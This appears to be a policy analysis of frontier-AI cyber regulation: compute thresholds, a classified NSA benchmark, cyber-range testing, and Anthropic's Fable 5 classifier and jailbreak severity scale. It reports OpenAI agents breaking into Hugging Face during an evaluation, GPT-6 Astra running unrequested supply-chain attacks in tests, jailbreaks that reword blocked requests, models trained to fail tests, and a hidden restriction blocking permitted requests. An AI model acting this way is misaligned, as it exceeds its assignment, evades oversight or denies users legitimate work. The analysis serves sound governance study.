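More training compute doesn't always produce a better model. OpenAI hasn't published compute figures for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. GPT-5 was more capable on most tasks. By Epoch's account, OpenAI had found that additional training after the first large run improved results more efficiently than a larger first run. Epoch expected the company to return to larger runs, so the reversal may have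 been temporary. A compute threshold used as a first filter doesn't have to rank models correctly, but one set between these two models would cover GPT-4.5 and miss the more capable GPT-5.

The American threshold may be too high to cover the leading Chinese models. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the Epoch estimates cited earlier. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard in July 2026. If those estimates are right, a model can compete with the American leaders at coding on a fifth of the compute that makes a developer subject to the state laws. The largest Chinese runs would probably exceed the EU threshold. A leaderboard covers only some tasks, and nobody outside Moonshot can confirm how much compute it used, but coding is close to the skill that worried Commerce about Fable 5.

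### How many models each line catches

The 10²⁶ threshold may miss capable models, and the 10²⁵ threshold is likely to cover a growing number of ordinary ones. In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* described systemic-risk models as the work of "a handful of companies". By June 2025, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. These are 90 per cent intervals, and they depend on investment continuing to grow. The paper also considers a moving threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. About 14 to 16 new models a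 year would meet it, and this much steadier number would be easier for a regulator with a fixed staff to handle. But developers would have to know how much compute their competitors had used, which most companies keep secret.

Lawmakers can also update a fixed number. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the EU threshold to reflect algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, though the text of July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them.

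Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. Cheaper hardware lets more companies exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, so a government that wants to supervise only the leading developers should raise it. Better algorithms let smaller training runs produce the same dangerous ability, so a government that wants to keep that ability under supervision should lower it. The AI Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. For cybersecurity, the case for lowering it is stronger, because a hospital's old software does not become safer when a more capable model appears.

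### Why a crude number is still useful

In its guidelines, the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's capabilities. It chose this measure because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* made the same point about the 10²³ threshold, which thousands of smaller companies may have to check their models against.

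Timing matters even more for the largest models. A developer has to reserve chips months before a training run, so it knows in advance roughly how much compute it will use. It can hire testers and secure its servers before there are any weights to steal. By the time the developer has a capability score, it may already be using the model internally.

Compute on this scale is also hard to hide. To perform 10²⁶ operations in three months, a developer needs about 32,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak. Other companies sell the chips, supply the electricity and often rent out the building, so a regulator can compare the developer's figure with their records.

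A crude compute threshold is also acceptable in the American laws because the duties it triggers are light. Developers mainly have to publish and report, so these laws can do without procedures like the EU's for contesting a model's classification and designating models. A ban on releasing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would be much harder to defend, because it would block weak models that exceeded the threshold and allow stronger ones that used less compute.

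A threshold still fails as a first filter if dangerous models fall below it, because nobody will then examine them. The EU's lower threshold reduces this risk but creates more unnecessary paperwork. The risk under the states' higher thresholds depends on whether the Chinese results are an exception or an early sign of what smaller training runs can achieve.

### Regulating the developer

The $500 million revenue test doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It can therefore only reduce the number of companies that face the heaviest duties. A rich company with a dangerous model trained on 5 × 10²⁵ operations stays outside all three state laws.

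The revenue threshold also exempts some frontier laboratories from part of the law. Investment does not count as revenue, so a new laboratory could raise $2 billion, spend $100 million on a training run above the compute threshold and sell nothing. It would have to publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but not write a risk plan. According to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, California's penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers. The main penalties in New York and Illinois have the same limit, so none of these penalties would apply to the new laboratory, even though it is the kind most likely to hurry a first product to market.

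Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative, a rule for companies that spend more than about $1 billion a year on frontier research, would cover the laboratory without revenue once its research budget was large enough, and a company that matched the leaders with less training compute if its total spending was high. It also suits risks that don't come from one released model, such as an employee stealing weights or researchers relying on an unreleased model to write the company's own security software. SB 53 already addresses some of these risks by requiring a large developer's plan to deal with internal use and the security of unreleased weights.

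Newsom's experts were more sceptical of rules based on the developer. In the threshold chapter of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), they advised against generic measures of company size, such as headcount, because small AI companies can build important models and large companies may do little with AI. This criticism only partly applies to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, because spending on frontier research is a more specific measure than headcount. The experts considered compute the most attractive measure of cost, but thought it best combined with other measures.

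Spending is also hard to define. A company that uses the same chips to train models and serve customers has to divide the chips' cost between research and operations, and its accountants can choose a division that keeps research spending below $1 billion. Compute is easier to check because each computing operation either went into the model or didn't.

Developers can also divide a business between companies. The state laws therefore include the revenue of affiliates, which they define by control, in a developer's total, so a laboratory owned by a large retailer counts as large. But if one company trains the model and an independent partner sells it, the partner's revenue doesn't count, because neither company controls the other.

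Tests based on size or spending do not cover a small team that distils a capable model for a few million dollars and publishes the weights. A threshold low enough to include that team would also cover university departments and start-ups with no dangerous model. New York already exempts academic research at its accredited universities, even above 10²⁶ operations.

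## Measured capability: the cyber benchmark in the June 2026 executive order

A rule based on what a finished model can do would cover the small team's distilled model, however little compute went into it. On 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in his letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order targets capability by directing agencies to test AI models for hacking ability and to designate those above a threshold as "covered frontier models". The test is secret, and the threshold is too, according to press accounts.

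### The definition in the order

The order sets out a procedure where a statute would normally give a definition. Section 3(a) gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold for designation. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the decision. He must consult White House advisers and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), among others. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

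The test does not measure compute, size, revenue or any danger other than hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered if it were poor at breaking into computers.

Designation leads to a voluntary arrangement. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. It can then give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days come before the release to partners rather than the public launch, so a developer that starts with a few selected companies, as Anthropic did with its first Mythos model, would have to approach the government before any of them. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the period was 90 days in a draft Trump abandoned in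 May, and that an early draft would have made the review mandatory.

Designation could also help defenders. Section 2 directs CISA to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier for operators such as rural hospitals to obtain. The hospital programmer might therefore get access to a powerful model partly because the government had designated it.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. This limit does not apply to other laws, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Lutnick could therefore impose a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law without contradicting the order. A developer that declines the NSA's review could face the same kind of requirement. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies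 government contracts and research funding as further sources of pressure. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

### What followed the August deadline

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official said the framework was complete but declined to describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework for working with developers. The official said the White House would not "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

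On 4 August, officials went over the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). People briefed on the meetings told Axios that a covered model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" had a clear meaning (*Scoop*, 2026). While a model was under review, its developer would limit its own employees' access to it, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

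According to a second report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, the White House did not let the companies scan or photograph the text, so they have been working largely from memory. One source summarised the definition as the government telling developers "you know what I mean".

If these second-hand accounts are accurate, the framework has moved away from the order's target, a measured score above a threshold, and towards judgements about whether a model is "state-of-the-art" or a "national security risk". Officials may use the NSA's benchmark to make those judgements, but nobody has said so publicly.

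The reported exclusion of open models is hard to reconcile with the danger, because review before release matters most when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, since publication cannot be undone. The order refers to "AI models" without qualification, so the exclusion appears to come from the framework.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. No public report of a designated model has turned up either, though some may exist, since the order does not require the NSA to announce a designation. OpenAI and Google worked with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 and 3.5 Flash Cyber in July, when the framework was still unfinished.

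The administration's later public steps concern how companies control their own models. On 29 September six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets the accord as a turn towards lighter regulation. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates for some of these measures, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the three agencies also issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing.

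Those practices address a weakness in the order's timing. In July, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review that begins shortly before release comes too late to prevent such an accident. Axios also found that the framework included no process for publicly reporting such incidents.

### How testers measure hacking ability

The NSA's tests are secret, but public ones show what a cyber benchmark involves. Tests made up of separate problems, such as finding a known flaw in one program, show whether a model has particular skills but not whether it can combine them into an attack.

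Testers use a cyber range, a simulated network of computers that a model can attack without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a range in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. To attack a company's network, an intruder typically has to find a way in, steal passwords, move from one machine to the next and reach whatever the owner is protecting. An early mistake can make the later steps impossible.

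Long attacks therefore magnify small differences between models. If a model has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step, the steps are independent and it cannot retry, its chance of finishing all 32 is 0.95³², or about 19 per cent. At 98 per cent per step, the chance is about 52 per cent. A modest improvement in reliability at each step could more than double a model's success rate, which is one reason a new release can surprise a government.

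The score also depends on whether the benchmark counts steps or complete attacks. A model that completes 31 of the 32 steps scores 97 per cent on the first measure but fails on the second, because it has not taken over the network. Counting steps gives earlier warning, while counting complete attacks is closer to measuring the harm. However, an attacker who can steal patient records at the twentieth step may not need the last one.

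Each run is expensive, so testers may do only a few, which leaves the result partly to luck. If the threshold is five complete attacks in ten attempts, a model whose true success rate is 30 per cent will reach it about 15 per cent of the time, and one whose true rate is 60 per cent will miss it about 17 per cent of the time. With a hundred attempts and a threshold of fifty, the weaker model would almost never pass and the stronger would fail less than 2 per cent of the time, but the test would cost ten times as much.

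A range can also be easier or harder than a real target. If no security staff are watching the simulated network, a noisy attack that a hospital would notice may succeed. But a criminal group can give the model human help and months to work, which a tester usually won't.

AISI's 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, instead measured how often the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version, tested with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack means tampering with software that other people install.

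All of this behaviour occurred in simulation, so the figures don't predict how often customers would see it. But they reflect both what the model can do and what it does unprompted. A benchmark limited to "capabilities", the word used in the order, could give the same score to a model that attacks only when told to and one that also attacks unprompted.

### One model, several scores

The classifiers were switched off for the test, so the score measures what the model can do without them. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that developers also frequently supply models with reduced safeguards or none to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has completed more than 40 evaluations.

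Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, so a test without safeguards should give both roughly the same score, and a single legal threshold would cover both or neither. A test with safeguards would give them different scores, but the result for Fable 5 would hold only until someone found a serious jailbreak. Testing with safeguards suits decisions about public access, while testing without them suits decisions about how securely the developer must store the weights, because a thief would not keep the filters.

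The software around the model, which testers call a harness, can matter just as much. It passes the task to the model, carries out the model's actions and manages what the model can remember. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive problems that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses memory-management features designed by OpenAI (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

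ARC-AGI-3 isn't a hacking test, but hacking tests also need a harness. If a law set the threshold at 80 per cent without specifying the harness, Astra's results from the same day would have fallen above or below it depending on which harness was used. The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the fair figure for comparing models, since every model gets the same harness. A government worried about attacks has more reason to use the higher figure, because attackers can choose their tools. That figure is only the best result so far, and a better harness may raise it.

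METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, has had a similar problem. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave three different horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider the figures robust. METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. A law that imposed a duty at 40 hours could not be applied with that test, because the strongest models have reached the top of the scale.

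A legal threshold therefore has to specify the model's version and safeguards, the harness, the number of attempts and the scoring method, as well as the tools and the computing budget. The NSA may have specified all of this, but a developer that has not seen the benchmark cannot reproduce the result.

### OpenAI's finding about Astra

Developers already apply rules of this kind to themselves, so they have more experience with them than governments do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a company sets a capability level in advance, tests its models, and adds safeguards to any model that reaches it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many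 well-defended systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards before release for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. Reuters reported that the company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level. Axios notes that it was the first model to do so. The rollout began two days later with a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber functions for a small group of testers.

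OpenAI acted on two standards of proof in those 25 days, and a law has to choose between them. The law could restrict a model when the developer cannot rule out a dangerous ability, or only when someone has shown that the model has it. The first, precautionary standard gives developers more reason to test well, since poor tests rule out very little, while under the second, poor tests help them avoid restrictions. But no number of failed attempts proves that a model cannot do something, so the precautionary standard could in time cover almost every strong model.

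"Cannot rule out" is enough to justify a temporary pause or stricter storage, because these do little harm if the fear turns out to be wrong. A lasting limit on what customers can do should require a finding and evidence that others can examine. OpenAI's sequence of actions roughly followed this division.

The case also shows that a capability threshold can change a release without a government order. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the process and made the decision, and it can rewrite the framework at any time. A company under more financial pressure could interpret the same results differently.

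### Fair notice of a secret threshold

The US Constitution requires the government to give people fair notice of what a rule forbids before it punishes them. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside indecency findings against two broadcasters because the regulator had tightened its policy only after the programmes aired. The June 2026 order does not raise this problem directly, because a developer that ignores the voluntary framework breaks no law. The problem would be serious if Congress or an agency attached a penalty to the same secret threshold.

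The order allows a developer to ask whether its model is covered, but the answer would come late. Unlike a compute threshold, a secret score gives a developer no way to plan its security, staff or release date until the NSA has examined a model. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that much of the industry still did not know the covered models, the thresholds or the trusted partners. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

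One good reason to keep part of the test secret is that detailed offensive benchmarks could help attackers evaluate or improve their own systems, as Campus Technology notes. Another is that a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model on them, or train it to fail them.

Those reasons apply more to the test tasks than to the rest of the benchmark. An examining board can publish a syllabus, sample questions and the pass mark without releasing next year's paper. The NSA could likewise publish the kinds of attack it tests, the conditions, the threshold and what follows from a designation, while keeping the actual networks and flaws secret. Developers could then build their own practice tests and estimate where a model stands. Some would aim to score just below the threshold, as with any published threshold.

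Secrecy has also spread beyond the benchmark. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the administration implemented the order. In a post that Forlini quotes, Chris McGuire, the former State Department official quoted earlier on the Diffusion Rule, objected to regulating such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

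### Who can challenge a score

Section 5(c) of the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A developer could try to sue under general administrative law, but courts normally review only final decisions that have legal consequences, and a designation formally has none. It could still have large practical consequences if customers or government buyers treat it as a warning. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) describes the result as, in practice, a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge.

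On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration what appeal process developers would have, whether independent experts would take part and how officials would classify a model as a national security risk. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

A mandatory scheme would have to offer more, but perhaps not much more. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its wind farms near a US Navy site. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and to reply, but not to see the classified evidence. If a model failed a classified benchmark, almost all the useful evidence would be classified, so the developer would learn the result but couldn't check whether the tester had made a mistake.

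The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check for errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models before the agencies decide. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be a better check on technical errors than on political pressure.

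Political pressure is a concern because the same department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as warning that the trusted-partner provision could allow "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

A developer has a reason to dispute a score that is too high, but nobody has an equally strong reason to dispute one that is too low. The developer benefits from a low score, and the hospitals that might be attacked don't know the test took place. An independent retest would therefore be useful even when the developer accepts the score.

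### Models that change after the test

A benchmark score describes the version of a model that was tested. Thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that AISI found a later version of Mythos Preview much stronger than the one it had tested first. Both versions had the same name, so a designation based on the earlier result would have understated the later version's capability.

The officials' request for models that are nearly ready for release reduces this problem but leaves less time to fix anything. It also doesn't deal with changes after release. A developer can train the model further, let it use more computing power for each answer or connect new tools, and customers can connect tools themselves.

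A law could require a new test after each significant change, but it would have to define "significant". Compute is a poor measure, as the EU's one-third rule showed, and a new harness requires no training. A fixed expiry date is simpler. If every result expired after six months, for example, the developer would have to test again with the best tools then available. For published weights, a bad second result would serve only as a warning.

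### Absolute ability and uplift

The order's text seems to set an absolute standard, under which a model is covered when its ability reaches the threshold, whatever other models can do. The reported requirement of "state-of-the-art" capabilities makes the standard relative, so a model could lose its covered status when competitors overtake it, even though it would be just as capable of attacking a hospital.

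An uplift standard would instead compare the model with everything an attacker can already use. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was accelerating cyber threats. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* notes that models able to exploit flaws are already available as older commercial products, open-source versions and foreign or black-market copies, though newer ones such as Mythos are reportedly much more powerful. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that open-weight models have closed the gap. That claim looks too strong given CAISI's estimates of the lag, cited earlier, although those estimates measure general ability rather than cyber ability.

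Uplift is the better test for the order's purpose. Early access is meant to give defenders a head start, but the 30 days give them none if attackers already have an equally good model. An absolute threshold is easier to administer, so it is still useful as a permanent warning level. The NSA could use it to decide which models to examine, then compare those models with rival and open ones before asking for anything more.

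Even uplift does not necessarily lead to harm. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that the risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from an ability, and on how resilient society is. A model that finds a thousand flaws is dangerous if criminals get it first, but helpful if software companies do and their customers install the repairs. No one can tell from a score which will happen. The clearinghouse that section 2 of the order creates to coordinate the discovery and repair of flaws may therefore reduce harm more than the designation does.

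### Why measure ability at all

Despite these difficulties, hacking ability is much more closely tied to cyberattacks than compute, parameters or revenue are. It also remains relevant when developers change how they build models. A good cyber range will show that a model can take over a network, whether it gained that skill from a huge training run or from distillation.

Most of the objections above concern how the government runs its test. Officials can address them by publishing the conditions, repeating the runs, letting another laboratory check them and setting an expiry date. They cannot repair a compute threshold this way, because it measures something other than capability. However, testing every model on a cyber range would waste money, so a government still needs a cheap first filter, such as compute, to decide which ones to test.

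A reliable score would also leave the main political decisions open. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen and Fidler, 2026) warns that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. The bills then before Congress lend the warning some support, because they would give control to very different parties. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security slow or halt frontier models, while a bill by Senator John Kennedy would give a similar power to private actors. The FRONTIER Act would rely on the Commerce Department and independent auditors.

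A benchmark can show that a model completes a simulated attack in half its attempts. Choosing between these bills also requires judgments that a benchmark can't supply, such as whether a hospital should have the model before a foreign ally does, and how much useful work is worth giving up to prevent one break-in. Trump treated those judgments as matters of national security when he placed the test with the NSA, and the officials who make them don't have to explain their reasons in public.

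## Prompts: the filter added to Fable 5

A benchmark scores a whole model, but the provider of a hosted model has to judge millions of separate requests. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public again in July 2026 with a new filter against one kind of request. Lawmakers might copy this approach because a rule about prompts could leave translation, essay-writing and most programming unrestricted. The rule's effectiveness would depend on how well a filter can tell an attacker's request from a defender's.

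### The new classifier

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The hospital programmer is among the people most likely to notice, since her requests are almost the same as the Amazon team's.

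The figure of 99 per cent applies to one technique, not every attempt at misuse, and Anthropic did not give the number of attempts behind it, which a regulator would need. A tester who makes 300 independent attempts, all blocked, can be about 95 per cent confident that the filter misses fewer than 1 in 100. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 attempts, again all blocked.

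Fable 5's original cyber safeguards worked in two stages, SC Media reports, citing the model's system card. The first stage checked the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, for signs of misuse. A classifier then made the final decision on anything the first stage flagged.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company changes what a similar classifier blocks. Staff rewrite a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow, then produce new training examples from it and retrain the classifier. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. By 7 August, after several weeks of rewriting, it had cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in its own tests.

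### The safety margin

Requests range from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous, and Anthropic deliberately sets the filter's cutoff on the harmless side, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The filter therefore also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic calls this band the safety margin. Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier Anthropic model.

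The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak, because someone who gets only slightly past the filter reaches answers that were probably harmless. Anthropic describes the Amazon technique as this kind of jailbreak. Counting jailbreaks could therefore mislead a regulator. A wider margin gives users more harmless answers to unlock, so the count may rise while dangerous answers become harder to reach. If a law fined providers for every jailbreak, they could reduce their fines by narrowing the margin.

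The system passed blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so the programmer still got an answer, though from a weaker model. An attacker might get one too, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped him, because Opus 4.8 found the same flaws in Anthropic's comparison. Rerouting requests this way withholds only what Fable 5 can do beyond Opus 4.8. That makes sense if the aim is to deny attackers uplift, but it would not satisfy an official who wants no model to find such flaws for foreigners.

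At launch, Anthropic also limited requests about developing frontier language models without telling the users affected, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It later made the restriction visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff", according to Fortune (2026). A law could require developers to disclose such restrictions with little extra work, and users cannot contest a block they don't know about. However, an attacker who sees the notice also learns to try different words.

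### Rare attacks among ordinary requests

If attacks are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly innocent requests. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its filter catches 99 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others. The filter stops 990 attacks but also blocks 99,990 innocent requests, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the blocked requests are malicious.

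The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, the share of innocent requests that the filter blocks. The table keeps the other numbers the same:

| False-positive rate | Innocent requests blocked | Innocent requests blocked per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 101 |
| 0.4% | 39,996 | 40 |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 5 |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 1 |

Making the filter stricter soon blocks many more innocent requests for each extra attack it stops. Raising the catch rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent would stop nine more attacks. If the false-positive rate rose from 1 to 2 per cent as a result, the filter would block another 99,990 innocent requests, or about 11,000 for each extra attack stopped. Whether that is justified depends on how much harm the nine attacks would have done, which the filter's error rates don't measure. It might be justified if one of them would have shut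 down a hospital, but clearly not if all nine were attempts by teenagers to deface a school website.

Anthropic has published two figures that give a rough idea of how common misuse is, but neither measures the share of requests that are malicious. At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure covers several topics, predates the new classifier and counts sessions, which can contain many requests. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These are only some of the accounts it banned, because it chose those whose activity it had enough detail about.

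*Made with Fable 5.1*, which Anthropic published in September, reports 60 per cent fewer false positives in cybersecurity, the same reduction as from the first row of the table to the second. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives a similar figure, but for all cyber interventions per session and only for some users. Anthropic was able to remove many of the mistaken blocks within a few months, which would have been harder if a law had fixed the filter's settings in July.

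Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different models, told Axios that his users already wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. A filter that drives programmers to a provider with weaker safeguards may make misuse harder to detect.

### Thirty days of records

A filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attacker who keeps trying. If each reworded version of a blocked request had a 1 per cent chance of getting through, and the attempts were independent (real ones are not), 100 versions would give a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A provider can stop a persistent attacker sooner if it can see the earlier attempts.

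Anthropic's reason for keeping records was that some campaigns become visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples. From the launch on 9 June, Anthropic required business customers to let it, or the cloud company through which they used Fable 5, keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. The rule mainly affected organisations with "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the provider stores neither. Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations.

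By default, no employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, for example after an automated system flags possible harm, and Anthropic logs every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. According to Security Boulevard (2026), Anthropic also promised not to train new models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety.

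These limits don't help a hospital that has promised patients that no outside company will store their data. If the programmer pastes a sample record with her code, an outside company stores that record for a month.

Businesses objected, and Anthropic partly gave way within three months. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* notes that only a month earlier, OpenAI had announced a way to monitor safety without keeping customers' prompts. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. It planned to phase this in from the autumn. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that in late November the 30-day rule was still the default, even for the new Fable 5.2, but eligible customers could temporarily use the models without retention for their own internal applications.

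The real-time classifiers still check those customers' requests. But Anthropic argued in June that it needed stored prompts to detect slow attacks, and it now does without them for these customers. It may consider established businesses a small risk, but an intruder who takes over an employee's account at one of them would get the same privacy.

A law requiring every provider to keep 30 days of records would prevent competition from weakening this safeguard. It would also leave every provider holding confidential questions and source code that thieves would want to steal and the police or lawyers in civil cases could demand.

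### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

On 12 June, Commerce officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how serious the Amazon finding was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

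The person scoring a jailbreak gives it points on four axes and adds them up to find the level:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | The same technique works on many |
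| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works almost at once |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | A trusted reporter has kept it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. The scorer can raise that level, for example if the developer has no quick remedy, but can't lower it.

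Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw found in 2021 in Log4j, a widely used logging component. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a higher score because it gave an attacker something new. The same jailbreak today would provide no capability gain, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. The model behaves the same way in both cases, but the other available tools have improved.

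The Amazon finding would probably score zero too, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. Anthropic, which lost its product for 18 days, has therefore proposed a scale that would rank the reason for the shutdown at or near the bottom. Uplift is a sensible thing to measure, so this doesn't prove bias. But it matters whether the scorer considers only the answers in the report or also what the same technique could unlock on harder targets, which is what Commerce and Anthropic disputed.

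A second weakness of measuring against other tools is that companies could cite each other's models to justify low scores. If three companies release equally dangerous models in the same month, and an attacker can get the same help from each, a jailbreak of any one adds little to what he can do. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date, or by scoring all three releases together. It would also have to date every score, because one new open-weight model could lower many of them at once.

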